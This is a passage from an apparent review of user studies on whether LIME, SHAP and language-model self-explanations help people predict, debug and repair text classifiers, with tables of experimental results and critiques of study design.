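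Inaccurate scores can't be the whole explanation, though. Two further groups worked with a logistic regression, a linear model whose word weights describe it exactly. In training, participants who saw those weights changed 36.7% of the model's labels, against 8.2% for those who saw nothing. At test, when neither group saw highlights, they changed 16.0% and 15.0%. Seeing the weights in training didn't help participants predict the labels better either (54.5% against 53.1%). So people can use perfectly faithful scores while they see them, yet learn very little that they can apply to other reviews.

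### Local scores and global word lists

Participants who had seen the cue words changed 31.6% of BERT's labels at test, compared with 12.4% for those without explanations. The estimated effect is 18.7 points, with an interval from 10.8 to 26.6. The list of cue words stayed the same throughout, so participants had 20 chances to learn it, whereas a LIME explanation covers one review and can score the same word differently in the next. The list also includes words that aren't in the review, so it can suggest words to add, while LIME can only point to words to remove or replace. At test, 18% of the insertions contained a cue word.

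This supports giving people a global summary, but it doesn't show that global explanations are better than local ones in general. The successful group had a word list, but its scores also came from a different source than the LIME group's. When people saw only the linear imitation's weights, shown as highlights, the gain at test was 7.3 points, just short of significance. No group saw a word list compiled from LIME or SHAP scores over many reviews, which might have worked as well. The task also rewards knowing which words push the model one way or the other, so a list of those words comes close to giving people the answers.

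The linear model, a global imitation of BERT, disagreed with it on about one review in eight, and the linear model's weights can't explain BERT's labels on those reviews. A developer who finds a suspicious word in a global list should therefore still test it on the original model.

### Does simulation measure understanding?

Simulation results matter for debugging only if simulation measures whether a person understands a model, and if that understanding enables them to debug it. If both are true, the weak results for LIME on text count against it as a debugging tool.

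When people predict a model's output better with explanations in a well-designed test, they have probably learned something about the model, since they can't get the answers from the explanation or the task. But a lack of improvement doesn't show that they learned nothing. The group that saw cue words predicted BERT's labels no better than the group without explanations (55.7% against 57.1%), yet changed two and a half times as many of them. Its members therefore knew something true about BERT that the prediction test didn't detect.

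Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations without learning how the model combines them. To predict a label, a person has to weigh all the evidence in a text at once. They cite a study of models that estimate property prices, in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight. Debugging often requires less, since a developer can notice that "Posting" pushes a post towards Atheism without predicting the label of any post.

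A defender of LIME can also argue that the explanations contain the information and that poor results reflect the participants' limits. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* by replacing people with software agents. They trained each agent, a small neural network, on data points, explanations and correct answers, then tested it on new cases.

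On the census data that Hase and Bansal used, agents trained on 16 examples correctly predicted 82.3% of the income model's outputs without explanations and 94.2% with LIME. Hase and Bansal's students improved from 70.7% to 81.9% with LIME. The two gains are similar in percentage points, but LIME eliminated 67% of the agents' errors and 38% of the students'. With LIME and 100 training examples, the agents predicted every output correctly.

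The agents had an easier test than the students, however. Their input included the explanation of the record they had to predict, along with LIME's estimate of the output, which Hase and Bansal withheld from students in the forward test. When the agents received only LIME's weights, their accuracy after 16 examples was 86.3%, which was 4 points higher than without explanations and within the margin of error. Their accuracy reached 96.3% only with 1,000 examples, against 88.7% without explanations. The agents also went through their training examples 350 times, while the students had to rely on memory.

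These agents therefore show that LIME's scores for a record contain useful information about the model's output on that record, but not that anyone could use the scores for some texts to predict the labels of others. Chen and colleagues recommend using the agents to screen explanations before a user study, and warn against treating the agents' accuracy as a forecast of how well people will do. An agent's failure is probably more informative than its success, because if an agent learns nothing from 1,000 explained examples, there is little reason to expect a person to learn more from 16.

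On text, explanations have helped software little more than they have helped people when explanations of the test items are withheld. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, four language models studied 20 examples and then predicted the outputs of text classifiers. LIME explanations of those examples significantly improved the predictions of only one model and significantly worsened those of another. LIME ranked first among the attribution methods tested, which included Kernel SHAP, but its average lead over the others was at most 0.4 percentage points and was not significant.

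The study also shows why a test should balance correct and incorrect outputs. The classifier was wrong on half of the film reviews used. With no explanations or examples, the language models' answers matched the true label on more than 90% of these reviews but matched the classifier's output on only about half, because the language models were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. In an unbalanced sample from an accurate classifier, the same approach would have matched most of the outputs, and the language models would have seemed to understand the classifier very well. The language models were fairly small and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones might benefit more from the explanations.

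### Does understanding enable debugging?

Chen and colleagues give a counterexample to the second premise from two experiments with crowd workers, with 20 people for each type of explanation. In the first, participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and said whether the predicted price would rise if the item were longer. In the second, they looked at plots of the scores for 1,000 records at a time and decided whether a model's training data contained a bug. The bug replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38.

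| Explanation | Predicting the effect of a change | Detecting the bug |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 67.4% |
| None (model's output only) | 48.6% | 40.7% |

LIME helped people predict the model's output but not find the bug, and SHAP did the opposite. This fits how the methods work. LIME fits a slope near one input, and the furniture question is about that slope. The bug affects a pattern over many records, which plots of SHAP scores can reveal even if no single explanation looks odd.

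The two experiments show that a developer can't infer success at debugging from success at simulation. They don't show which method is better for text, because both used numerical data and their datasets, displays and tasks differed. Beyond predicting a model's output, a person debugging it has to know the task well enough to recognise wrong behaviour. Repair experiments, in which people's feedback changes the model, test this step more directly.

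If an explanation helps people predict a model's output, that is some evidence that it conveys facts about the model, and some of those facts may help with debugging. LIME's failure to improve people's predictions on text is weak evidence that it will fail as a debugging tool, since noticing one word the model shouldn't rely on is easier than predicting labels.

### When language models explain themselves

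A language model can also explain its own answer in sentences, so the user doesn't have to interpret word scores. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict the answers of GPT-4, by then an old model. The yes-or-no questions depended on background facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

In the first phase, 28 volunteers each saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, which was either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written afterwards. The study used 50 questions with seven follow-ups each. Language models wrote three of the seven. Each of the other four was the original question with a specific kind of change, such as replacing "all" with "some"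 or adding relevant facts.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The rise in accuracy amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth count it as a benefit, but they report no significance test, and practice could account for a difference this size because the explanations always came in the second phase. Confidence rose much more, and on these figures most of that rise was unjustified.

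The volunteers' comments help explain the result. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. After reading that some programmes give free lunches to eligible pupils, one participant correctly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations misled people. One compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant who had been right without that explanation wrongly concluded from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

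Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models as participants and found that explanations raised scores by an average of about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. Each model first had to judge whether it could infer the answer. Without explanations, the weaker model scored only 40.5% on one type of follow-up. That is below chance for a yes-or-no question, which suggests that declining to answer counted as an error. If so, part of the gain came from answering more questions. The models' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so the models are poor substitutes for human participants.

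Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, carried out a larger test with no human participants. They collected answers and explanations from 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Most of the cases were descriptions of people, such as patients who might have heart disease, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two or so details. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure was the share of prediction errors that the explanation eliminated:

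normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Software's gain from explanations ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model that wrote them. On the same scale, Hase and Bansal's students gained about 3% from LIME on film reviews, and Hong and Roth's volunteers gained about 5% from GPT-4's explanations. The tasks differ too much to rank the results, but the figures again show that software tends to gain more from explanations than people do.

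Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men, saying that it would avoid taking active measures. When the sexes of the two groups were swapped, it chose to swerve. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result on different tasks, where explanations from two ordinary models did not help any of five predictors. After the models were given extra training to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific claims that were often false.

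When a model's explanation improves prediction, most of the benefit may come from general reasoning about the case. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain, which had been around 30–36%, fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, step-by-step reasoning raised exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, far more than single words did. When the judge used reasoning from one model, Llama-3-8B, to predict the other two, exactly correct predictions still rose by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama itself. A developer looking for a bug needs to know what is peculiar to one model, and an explanation that fits several models equally well is unlikely to show that.

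## Experiments that compare SHAP and LIME with human users

Most of the evidence so far concerns LIME alone. Studies that tested both LIME and SHAP with people measured different things. Some measured whether users could predict the model's output or make better decisions, while others asked only which explanation people preferred or which method's scores matched their intuition. Several used tabular data, where the two methods may behave differently than on text.

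### Predicting the output of AI-text detectors

The fullest comparison on text is *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, by Loris Schoenegger, Yuxi Xia and Benjamin Roth. They studied three detectors, which are classifiers that label a text as human-written or machine-generated. Two were versions of RoBERTa trained for this task, which labelled 99% and 92% of the study's texts correctly. The third, DetectGPT, relies on a general language model with no such training. To save time, the team ran a cut-down version of it, which labelled 74% correctly. The texts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, were 50 to 150 words long and covered subjects such as medicine, finance and computer science.

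The 36 participants were students with a background in computer science, and 27 of them had never worked with explanation methods. Each participant saw one detector and one type of explanation (LIME, SHAP or Anchors), so each method had 12 users, four per detector. Participants first studied 18 texts with the detector's outputs and predicted its outputs on 18 others. They then studied the first 18 again with explanations, and predicted the outputs on the other 18 again without explanations. After each explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it showed why the detector made its decision, that it showed how the detector works, and that it would help them predict the detector's behaviour.

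| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value | Shows why | Shows how | Will help me predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | .006 | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | .551 | 3.06 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 | 2.57 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

Accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points in the LIME group. The paper gives the fall as 13.12%, which is relative to the starting accuracy. Each group made 216 predictions per round, and the published figures imply that 38 of the LIME group's predictions changed from right to wrong after LIME and 17 changed from wrong to right.

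The SHAP group gained five correct predictions out of 216, which could easily be chance. If the predictions are independent, a 95% interval for the change runs from about −4 to +8 percentage points. The experiment therefore supports the claim that LIME made people worse at predicting these detectors' outputs, but not that SHAP made them better. The two groups' changes differ by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 9 under the same assumption.

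In their ratings, LIME users tended to agree that the explanations would help them predict the detector, but they then predicted it less accurately. The four people who saw LIME explanations of the 92% detector gave the highest ratings of all nine groups, yet their accuracy fell from 68.1% to 56.9%, which tied for the largest drop in the study.

### Why the LIME group did worse

The explanations always came second, so practice or fatigue could have affected the later predictions. But the SHAP and Anchors groups worked in the same order and their accuracy didn't fall, so order alone can't account for the LIME result.

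The small groups are a bigger worry because the significance test treats the 216 predictions as independent, but they came from only 12 people. The net loss of 21 correct answers is less than two per person, so a few participants who tried less hard in the second round could have caused much of it. However, the LIME groups' accuracy fell for all three detectors, by 11, 11 and 7 points, and the overall result would remain significant after correcting for the three methods tested. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

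Even if the effect is real, it may not come from how LIME calculates scores. Schoenegger and colleagues used each package's standard display, so LIME users saw only the ten most influential words while SHAP users saw a score for every word, a difference the team suspects contributed to the result. Readers may see ten highlighted words, unlike a fully coloured text, as a rule they can memorise and apply elsewhere. The experiment did not test SHAP with only ten words or LIME with every word, so it cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the display.

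To match SHAP's running time, the team also limited LIME to 1,000 altered copies of each text for the RoBERTa detectors and 500 for DetectGPT, instead of the usual 5,000. They explained each text five times with each method and measured the agreement between runs on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME averaged 0.14 and SHAP 0.70. SHAP's agreement was perfect for the two RoBERTa detectors because Partition SHAP involves no random sampling. Another run of LIME would have given participants noticeably different scores, so some of what they learned was probably noise, and LIME might have done less harm with more copies.

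Participants could also do well without understanding the detectors. Hase and Bansal's test included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, but this one could not, because the best detector made only three errors on 305 texts. Anyone who could recognise ChatGPT's style could predict most of that detector's outputs, which may be why accuracy was around 70–75% before people saw any explanations. An explanation that draws attention to single words might lead such a person to abandon a good strategy. LIME users could then have learned something true about the detectors and still scored worse.

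The team selected pairs of texts with similar explanations, so that what people learned from one text would be more likely to apply to its partner in the test. This choice favoured the explanations, but no method led to a significant improvement.

### Automatic scores for the same explanations

Schoenegger and colleagues also ran automatic tests on all three methods and on random scores.

| Test | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | Random scores |
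|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (share of hits) | 0.546 | 0.692 | 0.589 | 0.565 |
| Fall in accuracy after masking ten words | 46.9% | 50.4% | 28.3% | 51.2% |
| Rewritten ending (share of hits) | 0.587 | 0.774 | 0.289 | 0.498 |

In the pointing game, which uses spliced documents, SHAP clearly beat random scores on average, while LIME was no better than random. LIME nearly matched SHAP on DetectGPT (0.631 versus 0.635) but scored below random on the two RoBERTa detectors (0.605 and 0.402).

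The masking test covers texts that the detector had labelled correctly. Masking the top-ranked words should reduce accuracy more than masking random ones, but random masking caused the largest fall. This is probably because the detectors react to damaged text in general. Schoenegger and colleagues warn that missing words may themselves be a cue for telling human from machine writing, and they noticed that random replacements made the detectors more likely to label texts as human-written. If ten masks make a detector give every text the same label, it will mislabel about half of a balanced set, whichever words the masks cover. The falls for LIME, SHAP and random scores are all close to half. The test therefore gives no evidence that either method found the important words, and SHAP's small lead over LIME means little.

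In the rewritten-ending test, a language model replaced the end of each text, starting further back each time until the detector's label changed. An explanation passed if its average score for the new label was higher in the new ending than in the unchanged beginning. SHAP passed for 77% of texts, LIME for 59% and random scores for 50%. Because this test uses no masks, it is better evidence that SHAP was more faithful here.

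SHAP's two clear wins both came from tests where the right answer was a block of neighbouring words. These tests suit Partition SHAP, the version used in this study, because it scores neighbouring words together. They are weaker evidence of its ability to find a single stray word, as a developer looking for "Posting" would need to do.

LIME outperformed SHAP on a linear classifier of film reviews in *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024). The study measured how closely the words' scores matched the changes in the classifier's output when the researchers altered those words. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the correlation was 0.91 for LIME and 0.78 for SHAP. SHAP took 40 seconds per explanation and LIME took about one. With 10,000 words, SHAP needed more than the 64 gigabytes of memory available. SHAP's lead on AI-text detectors may therefore not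 hold for every text classifier.

### Predicting a model of house prices

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) also had people predict a model's output, but with tabular data. Their neural network used five features to classify Boston homes as low-, medium- or high-priced. The 46 participants had experience in machine learning or data science; 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations.

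The researchers labelled the features F1 to F5 because, in a trial run, people had relied on what they already believed about things like crime rates instead of reading the explanation. It would be hard to do the same with text, because readers already know what a word like "terrible" means. That makes it harder to tell whether someone has learned from an explanation or is using common sense.

Participants first answered questions about how the features affected the model's output. SHAP users scored 13.7 points on average and LIME users 11.4, but the difference was not significant (p = .12). Participants then studied three homes with explanations, one from each price class, and predicted the model's output for two others. SHAP users got 15 of 44 predictions right and LIME users got 20 of 48, compared with the third expected from guessing.

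Next, participants saw explanations of homes that the model had misclassified and of homes close to the border between two classes, then answered the same questions again. LIME users got 31 of 48 predictions right and SHAP users 23 of 44. Jalali and colleagues also awarded points for identifying a home's true price class and for suspecting that the model was wrong. On this combined score, LIME users did significantly better than SHAP users (p = .029). When the researchers compared only the counts of right, wrong and "don't know" predictions, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = .203).

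LIME's lead therefore depends on how one scores the answers and on just two test homes, both of which the model had misclassified. Some of the improvement in both groups could come from practice, because the questions were the same, and there was no group without explanations. Still, the result suggests that people who debug text models could try reading explanations of misclassified and borderline texts, not just of texts that the model gets right.

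### Agreement with intuition

The paper that introduced SHAP also included a test with people, but it involved neither text data nor a trained model. Lundberg and Lee gave crowd workers short stories with simple rules and asked them to divide the credit for the outcome. In one story, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the other, three men jointly win $1 for each question that the best scorer among them answers correctly. The men score 5, 4 and 0, and 52 people divided the $5 among the three men.

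For the sickness score, the Shapley value of each symptom is 1, the average of the 5 points it adds if it comes first and the 3 it subtracts if it comes second. For the three men, the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The first two men each get half of the $4 that either could have earned, and the first also gets the extra dollar that only he could have earned. Lundberg and Lee report that the most common human answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods.

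This is good evidence that Shapley's rule matches common ideas about sharing credit, but the task suits SHAP because Shapley devised the rule for dividing winnings. A developer who wants to know what happens without a certain word needs a different calculation, even if 1 seems a fairer answer for each symptom. If the patient has both symptoms and the cough goes away, the sickness score rises from 2 to 5, so the cough's effect is −3. The calculation used earlier for LIME on "not good" also gives −3 for each symptom.

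The crowd workers also knew the complete rule before they divided the credit. A developer has to infer an unknown rule from the scores, and the experiment did not test whether SHAP makes this easier.

### Which explanations people prefer

Several comparisons rely on users' ratings, which are easier to collect than predictions. In one, three software researchers rated LIME and SHAP explanations of a text classifier that separates reports of bugs in open-source projects' code from other messages sent to the projects. They rated both tools' explanations for 3,090 messages on four criteria: whether the highlighted words related to the label, were unambiguous, fitted the context and gave insight into the model. On a scale from −4 to 4, the median score was 2.67 for SHAP and 2.00 for LIME.

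SHAP scored higher mostly because it showed phrases. For one message it highlighted "the connection might change", where LIME highlighted separate words such as "connection" and "same". The two methods scored almost the same on insight, and one rater's scores showed no overall difference between them. The raters were also the study's authors. They had predicted that SHAP would do better, and they could recognise its explanations by the phrases. They often liked explanations of wrong predictions too, and about a fifth of these averaged above 3. The study therefore shows that phrases are easier to interpret than single words, but not that they make a faulty prediction easier to detect.

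In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Simons (2023) found no clear preference between LIME and Kernel SHAP. Nineteen people with a technical background saw explanations of a model that checked claims against Wikipedia passages. They rated how understandable and insightful the explanations were and whether they would rely on the model. The median ratings for both methods were close to 3 out of 5, while Integrated Gradients did better.

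LIME and Kernel SHAP received similar ratings even though their explanations differed. Over 100 claims, their rankings of the words had an average correlation of only 0.05. Simons used 300 altered copies per explanation because even that took about half an hour per claim. For a passage of more than 300 words, this is too few for a regression to determine a separate score for each word. Both methods' explanations were probably very noisy, so the similar ratings are weak evidence of how the methods would compare with adequate settings.

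Cesarini and colleagues also ran a user study, but they included SHAP only in their automatic tests. Their 42 participants saw explanations from LIME, Anchors and two global methods: the word weights of a logistic regression and the rules of a decision tree. Of the 39 who gave valid answers about which explanation of a film review they trusted most, 27 chose the logistic regression, two chose LIME and only one chose Anchors, although Anchors did most to shorten the time people took to classify a review. The researchers considered Anchors the most useful of the four for that reason, but they measured usefulness by speed, not accuracy, so the result doesn't show that Anchors led to better answers.

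### Fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method, TreeInterpreter, on a real task in which three professional analysts decided which financial transactions were fraudulent. The data was tabular. The researchers measured the accuracy and speed of the analysts' decisions, not how well they could predict the model's output.

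The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's fraud score, and finally both with an explanation. They were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate. All three explanation methods recovered some but not all of the lost accuracy. The explanations came last in this experiment too, so practice may have contributed to the recovery.

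The analysts liked LIME least. Jesus and colleagues think this is because its explanations varied much less from one transaction to the next. An explanation that looks nearly the same every time gives an analyst little help with a particular transaction.

Users' preferences between SHAP and LIME varied from study to study. Students predicting the output of AI-text detectors rated LIME above SHAP, the raters of bug reports preferred SHAP, the Delft participants rated the two about equally, and the fraud analysts put LIME last. The studies differed in their data, settings and users, so no single cause stands out. A developer choosing a method for a text classifier can't use any of these rankings to predict which one their colleagues will prefer, let alone which will help them.

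### How the display affects the result

The way software draws the scores in a chart or coloured text can change what users conclude. In the housing experiment, SHAP's charts had no fixed scale, so a feature could have a long bar even when every feature's contribution was tiny. Eight participants complained that the charts were confusing, and all eight said the changing scale had misled them. Coloured text can cause the same mistake. If the software gives the darkest shade to the highest-scoring word in each text, a word that barely matters in one text can look as important as a decisive word in another.

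LIME's housing charts described features by range, and the ranges changed between homes in the same price class, which many participants found inconsistent. For example, one explanation might refer to an F1 value below 0.26 and another to a value between 0.26 and 0.36. But the ranges also gave LIME users a threshold to apply to new homes. SHAP users had none, and more of them got the first question about F1 wrong. Standard LIME for text has no such ranges, so this advantage may not apply to text.

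In the Delft survey, the strength of the colours seemed to influence the rankings. Integrated Gradients came first in three of the five ranking questions. In the other two, which had shorter passages, it received the most votes for last place. LIME's and Kernel SHAP's colours were more intense on short passages, and participants seemed to have stronger opinions about them. The display also used red and green, which some participants found hard to tell apart. Jesus and colleagues recommend reducing visual differences between methods in an experiment, so that users respond to an explanation's content rather than its appearance. Schoenegger and colleagues deliberately kept the standard displays instead. Their results are therefore more relevant to someone who installs the two packages and uses them unchanged, but less informative about the algorithms.

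The problem can be much worse in languages written from right to left. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, found that standard SHAP and LIME charts can put the letters of Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew words in the wrong order. In Urdu, Arabic and Persian, which use Arabic script, the charts also separate letters that should join. The scores are unaffected because the fault is in Matplotlib, the Python library that draws the charts.

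To measure the damage, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as chart labels and had text-recognition software read them back. The table shows the character error rate, which is the number of single-character corrections needed to recover the word, divided by the word's length. The last column gives the error rate for large, correctly drawn labels, because the software makes mistakes even on those.

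| Language | Standard chart | Common workaround | Zia and Malik's correction | Large, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.236 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.361 | 0.374 |

The common workaround, which rearranges the letters before drawing them, fixes three of the languages but not Urdu, because it substitutes special characters that the Urdu font lacks. A version of Matplotlib released in June 2026 draws Arabic and Persian labels correctly without the workaround. But it reverses labels that a program has already rearranged, and it gives no warning. Developers who adopted the workaround could therefore find their charts unreadable after an update.

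Zia and Malik did not test their charts on people. The fault affects SHAP and LIME in the same way, so it would not obviously favour either in a user study. But it could hide a real difference between them, because people who can't read the labels can't benefit from better scores. Researchers who used the standard charts might then conclude that neither method helps Urdu speakers, when the obstacle was the lettering.

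### No direct comparison on debugging text models

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to SHAP or LIME and measured how well they found or repaired bugs in a text model. The closest is the bug-detection test by Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in which SHAP did better. However, that test used plots of numerical data, and reading those is very different from reading highlighted words in one text.

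Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing untrained users any of these explanations of AI-text detectors, but they recommend SHAP for exploring a model or dataset. The recommendation is based on the automatic tests of faithfulness and stability, since none of their participants looked for a bug. SHAP's stability helps a developer compare a model before and after a repair, because differences between the two explanations are less likely to be sampling noise.

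LIME's list of ten words may have misled people about the detectors' outputs, but a short list could still be the quicker way to notice a stray word like "Posting" and so find the bug.

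## Whether explanations help people find and repair bugs

After noticing a stray word like "Posting" in an explanation, someone still has to change the classifier so that it does better on new text. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats debugging as a decision problem. The developer sees some test inputs, the model's predictions and explanations from a method such as LIME or SHAP, then chooses a new model, which is scored by its accuracy on the test data. By this standard, an explanation is useful only if it leads to a better model than the developer would have produced without it. A fair experiment therefore needs a group that works without explanations.

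### The debugging loop

In their 2021 survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe explanation-based debugging as a loop. People see explanations of a model and give feedback on them, and a developer or a program uses the feedback to change the model. The loop can then repeat with the changed model.

Feedback on text classifiers usually consists of words that the model should not rely on. Some systems let people adjust the words' scores, correct the labels of training texts or approve general rules. In one hate-speech study, participants described their reasoning, for example that an insult directly before a hateful word should make both words count for more.

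The most direct of the three ways to use the feedback is to change the model's parameters. This is practical for naive Bayes, a simple classifier with a separate weight for each word, but few other models have parameters that people can read. When a person said that a word supported a label, one naive Bayes system raised the word's weight by 20% for that label and lowered it by 20% for the other. The change takes effect immediately, but according to the survey, nobody knows whether 20% is the best choice.

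A developer can instead change the training data and retrain. This can mean deleting words, correcting labels or adding texts that break the link between a cue and a label. The approach works with any type of model. The third option is to change the training process, for example by penalising the model for relying on words that people marked as irrelevant. When the survey appeared, no study had tested which option suits which task or model.

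A repair that improves one prediction can make the model worse overall. Someone who sees that the word "church" caused the newsgroup classifier to mislabel one post might delete the word, even though it is good evidence in most other posts. The survey therefore recommends showing people how each change affects overall performance and letting them undo it.

### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two debugging experiments with LIME on text in 2016. In the first, crowd workers judged which of the two newsgroup classifiers would work better in the real world. The original was right on 57.3% of the new web pages, and the cleaned version was right on 69.0%. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. They saw six posts, with the six most influential words for each classifier side by side.

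The experiment had four settings with 100 people each. Two used LIME and two used a "greedy" method that deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. For each method, one group saw random posts and the other saw posts chosen by submodular pick to cover a varied set of important words. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four settings. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with submodular pick than with random posts.

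No group had to choose between the classifiers without explanations, so the experiment shows that LIME beat another explanation method, but not how much either method helped. People who saw only the posts and predictions would probably have done badly, though nobody tested this. The original classifier was the worse one, but it was right more often on newsgroup posts, so anyone who counted mistakes would have leaned towards it.

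The task was also easier than ordinary debugging. Participants only had to notice which classifier used fewer irrelevant words, whereas a developer who has trained one model has no cleaned version to compare it with.

### Deleting words over three rounds

In the second experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each person saw ten posts, with ten influential words shown for each, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Ten people took part in the first round, which produced ten classifiers. Five people then worked on each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and five more on each of those, producing 250.

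Average accuracy on the web pages rose with each round, and more with submodular pick than with random posts. A round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. People removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random posts. At least half of the people selected 174 of those 200 words, and all of them selected 68.

The repair results are good evidence that people without training in machine learning can improve a text classifier with LIME. The participants never saw the web pages and did not know about the test, so they could not have tailored their choices to it. However, the 250 final classifiers are not independent results, because each builds on the choices of one of the first ten people.

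This experiment also had no group without explanations. People might have recognised "NNTP-Posting-Host" as a header by reading the posts, or picked out stray words from a list of the most common words in each newsgroup. A script that strips headers would have removed some of the same words in seconds. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from LIME and how much from deleting irrelevant words, however people found them.

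Two other results suggest that explanations did contribute. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes and still missed the serious problems in the data. They also showed students predictions from an image classifier that they had deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing LIME explanations and 25 did afterwards. The students saw the same ten images both times, so a second look may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

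### What 15 debugging studies covered

The 2021 survey shows that little other research had tested LIME or SHAP in this way. These counts come from its table of 15 studies. The categories overlap because one study can cover several tasks or bugs.

| Feature of the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Text classification | 13 |
| Naive Bayes, logistic regression or support vector machine | 10 |
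| BERT or RoBERTa | 2 |
| Misleading patterns already in the data | 10 |
| Wrong labels added by the researchers | 3 |
| Real participants | 10 |
| LIME | 2 |
| SHAP | 0 |

Of the ten studies with real participants, only the 2016 word-deletion experiment used LIME. The other LIME study, by Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting, used a simulated user. A program marked 20% of the words as relevant in advance, and the simulated user rejected any other word that LIME ranked highly. Unlike a real person, the simulated user never overlooks a word, so the result shows that the repair method can work with perfect feedback.

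According to research that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite, people giving feedback tend to comment on the few features that surprise them most and ignore the rest. Lay people are also poor at correcting scores numerically, so asking them which words to delete is safer than asking how much each word should count.

The bugs in these studies were often easy to find. Five of the 15 studies used 20 Newsgroups, and the survey repeats a criticism that simple preprocessing, such as deleting punctuation and names, could remove many of the faults. Another study found that feedback improved the model only slightly when it was already reasonably good.

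Most of the studies compared a model before and after debugging, or compared versions of the researchers' own system. Two made a more useful comparison, between people who debugged the model and people who labelled texts instead. A developer who has a few hours of someone's time could realistically have them label texts, which can improve a model without any explanations.

### When the worse model looks reasonable

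The original newsgroup classifier relied on plainly irrelevant words. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) tested whether people could identify the worse of two models when the difference was subtler. Both models were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which look for informative short phrases. For Amazon reviews, the worse model had trained for one pass through the data instead of eight, and its F-score was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the better model. For abstracts of scientific papers, the worse model had trained on only one narrow topic within each of computer science, mathematics and physics, and its F-score was 0.85, compared with 0.94.

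Participants saw one text to which both models had given the same label, with up to three words or phrases highlighted for each model. They chose the more reasonable model and said whether they were confident. A confident right answer scored 1 point and an unsure one scored 0.5. Wrong answers lost the same amounts, so guessing would average 0. In a second task, participants saw only the highlighted words and guessed the label. They scored points for matching the model's prediction, even if that prediction was wrong.

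The study compared nine methods, including two that highlighted text at random. LRP and Grad-CAM-Text, two of the others, use the network's internals.

| Highlighted text | Worse model, reviews | Worse model, abstracts | Label, reviews | Label, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
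| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

On the reviews, no method helped people identify the worse model significantly more than random highlighting did. The comparison with random highlighting makes this a stronger test than the 2016 experiments, because it shows how well people do without useful explanations. The best result on the abstracts, 0.12, was still close to guessing.

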